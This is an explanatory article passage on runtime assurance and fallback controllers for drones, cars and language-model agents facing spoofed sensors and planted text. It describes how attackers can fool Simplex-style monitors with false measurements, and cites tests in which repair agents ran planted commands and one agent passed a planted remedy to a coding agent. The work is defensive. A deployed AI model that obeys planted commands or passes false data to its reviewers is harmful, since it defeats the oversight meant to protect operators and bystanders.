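Many vehicles have a simpler fallback, such as stopping or landing. But the SpecGuard researchers point out that a drone that lands after every alarm may come down somewhere dangerous or be captured by the attacker. In the Iranian engineer's disputed account of the RQ-170's capture, the attackers first jammed the control link to force the drone into its fallback. Zhang and colleagues list stalling and braking among the possible effects of false radar objects, so an attacker may be able to block a road just by making a cautious car stop.

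Drastic fallbacks are also disruptive when the alarm is false. If a drone landed whenever the buoy's test gave a value above 20, it would land needlessly on about 18% of its 20-minute flights. Raising the threshold to 40 would reduce this to about one flight in 800, but detecting the attack would then take about 297 seconds, by which time it would have shifted the position by 15 metres.

A drone can reduce this problem by using two thresholds. When the sum reaches 10, it could slow down and compare its position with a camera image, which causes little disruption if the alarm is false. It would land only if the camera confirmed the error or the sum reached 40. Slowing down helps because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A car that needs 20 metres to brake from 60 km/h needs only 5 metres from 30 km/h.

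The safest fallback also depends on the vehicle. Aeroplanes can't stop in the air, so *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) suggests circling in a safe area. Handing control to a person works only if that person has reliable instruments and enough time. MCAS acted on false readings on the Lion Air plane on two consecutive days. The first day's crew landed safely, but the plane crashed the next day with a different crew.

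### A simple controller in reserve

Runtime assurance lets a complicated controller operate while a simpler one supervises it. In its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, a monitor checks the vehicle's state and switches to the simple controller before the vehicle becomes unsafe. Engineers have to prove only that the monitor and the simple controller are safe. The complicated controller could be a person, a neural network or a language model.

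Hobbs and colleagues describe how such a system saved an American F-16 in May 2016. A student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. His instructor radioed three times for him to recover. The automatic system levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up as the third call came, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

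The monitor has to act while the simple controller can still prevent an accident. For a car approaching a wall at speed v, with a maximum deceleration a, this means braking while the remaining distance is at least

v² / 2a

A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 28.6 metres to stop if it can decelerate at 7 metres per second squared. A monitor that brakes at this distance from an obstacle prevents the crash whatever the main controller does.

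But the proof assumes that the distance is correct. If an attacker makes the wall appear 10 metres further away, the monitor brakes 10 metres too late, and the car hits the wall at 43 km/h. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes the usual Simplex design, in which both controllers receive the same sensor data. The simple controller can compensate for a bad plan but not for a false reading.

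### What a monitor needs to know

In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) works out when such a monitor can still guarantee safety. Suppose an attacker can falsify q measurements, and the monitor may interrupt the main controller only when the system is actually too close to its limit. In a noise-free linear model, the monitor can guarantee safety only if the system stays observable after any 2q of its measurements are removed, which is the same condition Fawzi and colleagues found for recovering the true state. Otherwise, the attacker can make a dangerous state produce the same readings as a safe one.

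Al-Eryani simulated a mobile phone network in which a learned controller shifts load among six cells. The safe limit was a load deviation of 1, and the attacker falsified more measurements than the network could tolerate:

| When the monitor switches to the simple controller | Largest deviation | Switched at step |
|---|---|---|
| When one explanation of the readings, chosen by the attacker, is near the limit | 52.9 | Never |
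| When the ordinary best-fit estimate is near the limit | 0.77 | 14 |
| When it can't tell which explanation is right | 0.23 | 5 |
| When any possible explanation is near the limit | 0.58 | 13 |

The last rule is the most useful, because it protects the network without switching every time the readings are ambiguous. It worked only when the monitor projected its estimate forward to the present. Without that step, the estimate was out of date and the deviation reached 18.5. The rule also lets the attacker force the switch by making a dangerous state seem possible, so an attack that would have caused a safety failure can cause a loss of service instead.

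Trusted measurements can help more than additional ordinary ones. In one configuration, three counters that phones could not falsify raised the number of false measurements the network could tolerate from two to six. Placement also mattered, as the network could tolerate two false measurements when two counters were neighbours but only one when they were far apart. A narrower definition of safety can also help. When the limit applied to the network's total load instead of each cell's load, the network could tolerate three false measurements instead of one.

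These results come from a simulation in a single-author preprint, so the numbers may not apply elsewhere, but the need for a separate source of information is more general. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) also recommends using different sensors or algorithms so that a single fault is less likely to affect both the main system and its backup. For the car approaching the wall, the monitor could measure distance with radar while the planner used LiDAR.

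### Checking a language model's decisions

Nagaraja and colleagues treat the language model in their robot as an untrusted adviser, so other software must check whether its plan is safe. They describe an attack that succeeds because no independent component checks the meaning of a request before it reaches the motors. Huang and colleagues list possible defences including formal safety rules, enforcement while the robot is running, and oversight by several models.

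A check is most useful before an action that nobody can undo. For example, before a drone drops a parcel, ordinary code could require a downward-facing camera to detect a lawn below. Suppose the satellite position wrongly places the drone over a lawn on 1% of flights, and the camera software mistakes a road for a lawn 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, both occur on 0.05% of flights. If the camera software fails to recognize 3% of real lawns, the drone will bring back about 3% of its parcels unnecessarily.

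The benefit disappears if one attack can cause both errors. A camera with a vision-language model might be a poor check on landing sites, for example, because a false sign can mislead the model. Asking the main model to check its own facts is also unreliable. When Yang and colleagues told models to verify conflicting results, the models adopted false search answers only slightly less often.

### Limiting actions that can't be undone

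A system can give a language model more freedom when its mistakes are easy to reverse. One possible set of limits is:

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down or take another reading | Usually | None |
| Restart a program | Usually, after a short outage | A limit on restarts per hour |
| Change software or settings | Yes, with a saved copy | An approved source and a saved copy |
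| Drop a parcel, cut the motors or delete data | No | An independent measurement or a person's approval |

Whether an action is safe depends on the situation. Stopping is usually harmless in a warehouse but can be dangerous on a motorway. Small, reversible actions can also add up to a large error, as when a drone makes a series of small corrections and drifts 30 metres from its post. A limit on total movement would help only if the system measured that movement without using the false position data.

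Shah's tests provide some evidence for limiting actions. Telling repair agents to report problems without fixing them stopped most of the planted commands from being run, but one model still often ran them. Removing an agent's permission to make repairs is therefore safer than relying on an instruction, though an outage may then last until an engineer can carry out the repair.

### Asking a person or another model

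Human approval takes time as well. If an engineer needs two minutes to review each of 100 requests a day, the reviews take 3 hours and 20 minutes a day. If one request in 10,000 results from an attack, the engineer will see an attack only about once every 100 days and may get used to approving everything. Some decisions can't wait for approval. The F-16's instructor recognized the danger and called out repeatedly, but the aircraft had only seconds left.

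False data that mislead a machine can also mislead a person. During the Stuxnet attack, plant operators saw recorded readings on their screens, and the officers of the *Royal Majesty* followed a false position for more than a day. A repair agent can add true details to a false diagnosis, as in the attack by Pasquini and colleagues. A useful approval screen would therefore show evidence from outside the agent's report, such as a camera image or a fresh test of the server. A limited search found no experiment that measured how often people approve a robot's harmful action when false sensor data seem to justify it.

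Adding more language models as reviewers has the same weakness. If three reviewers each miss an attack 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three miss it only 0.1% of the time, but if they all fail on the same false log entries, the figure is still 10%. In the extreme case, Al-Eryani proves that a monitor that reads only messages from the agents it supervises can't guarantee safety against even one false channel if the attacker can falsify any of those messages. In practice a reviewer may still catch careless or absurd claims, but a coding agent accepted the planted remedy that Sentry's agent passed on.

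### Separating data from instructions

Software can also keep outsiders' text away from the model that issues commands. AIOpsShield does this for telemetry by replacing visitors' text with labels. In another design, one model would read the text and fill in a form with fixed fields, such as an error code and a time. A second model, which can issue commands, would receive only the form. This removes planted orders and repair advice, but also any detail the form has no field for.

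False values can still pass through. The LiDAR labels in Dorzhiev's robot could not contain an instruction, but the forged scans misled it.
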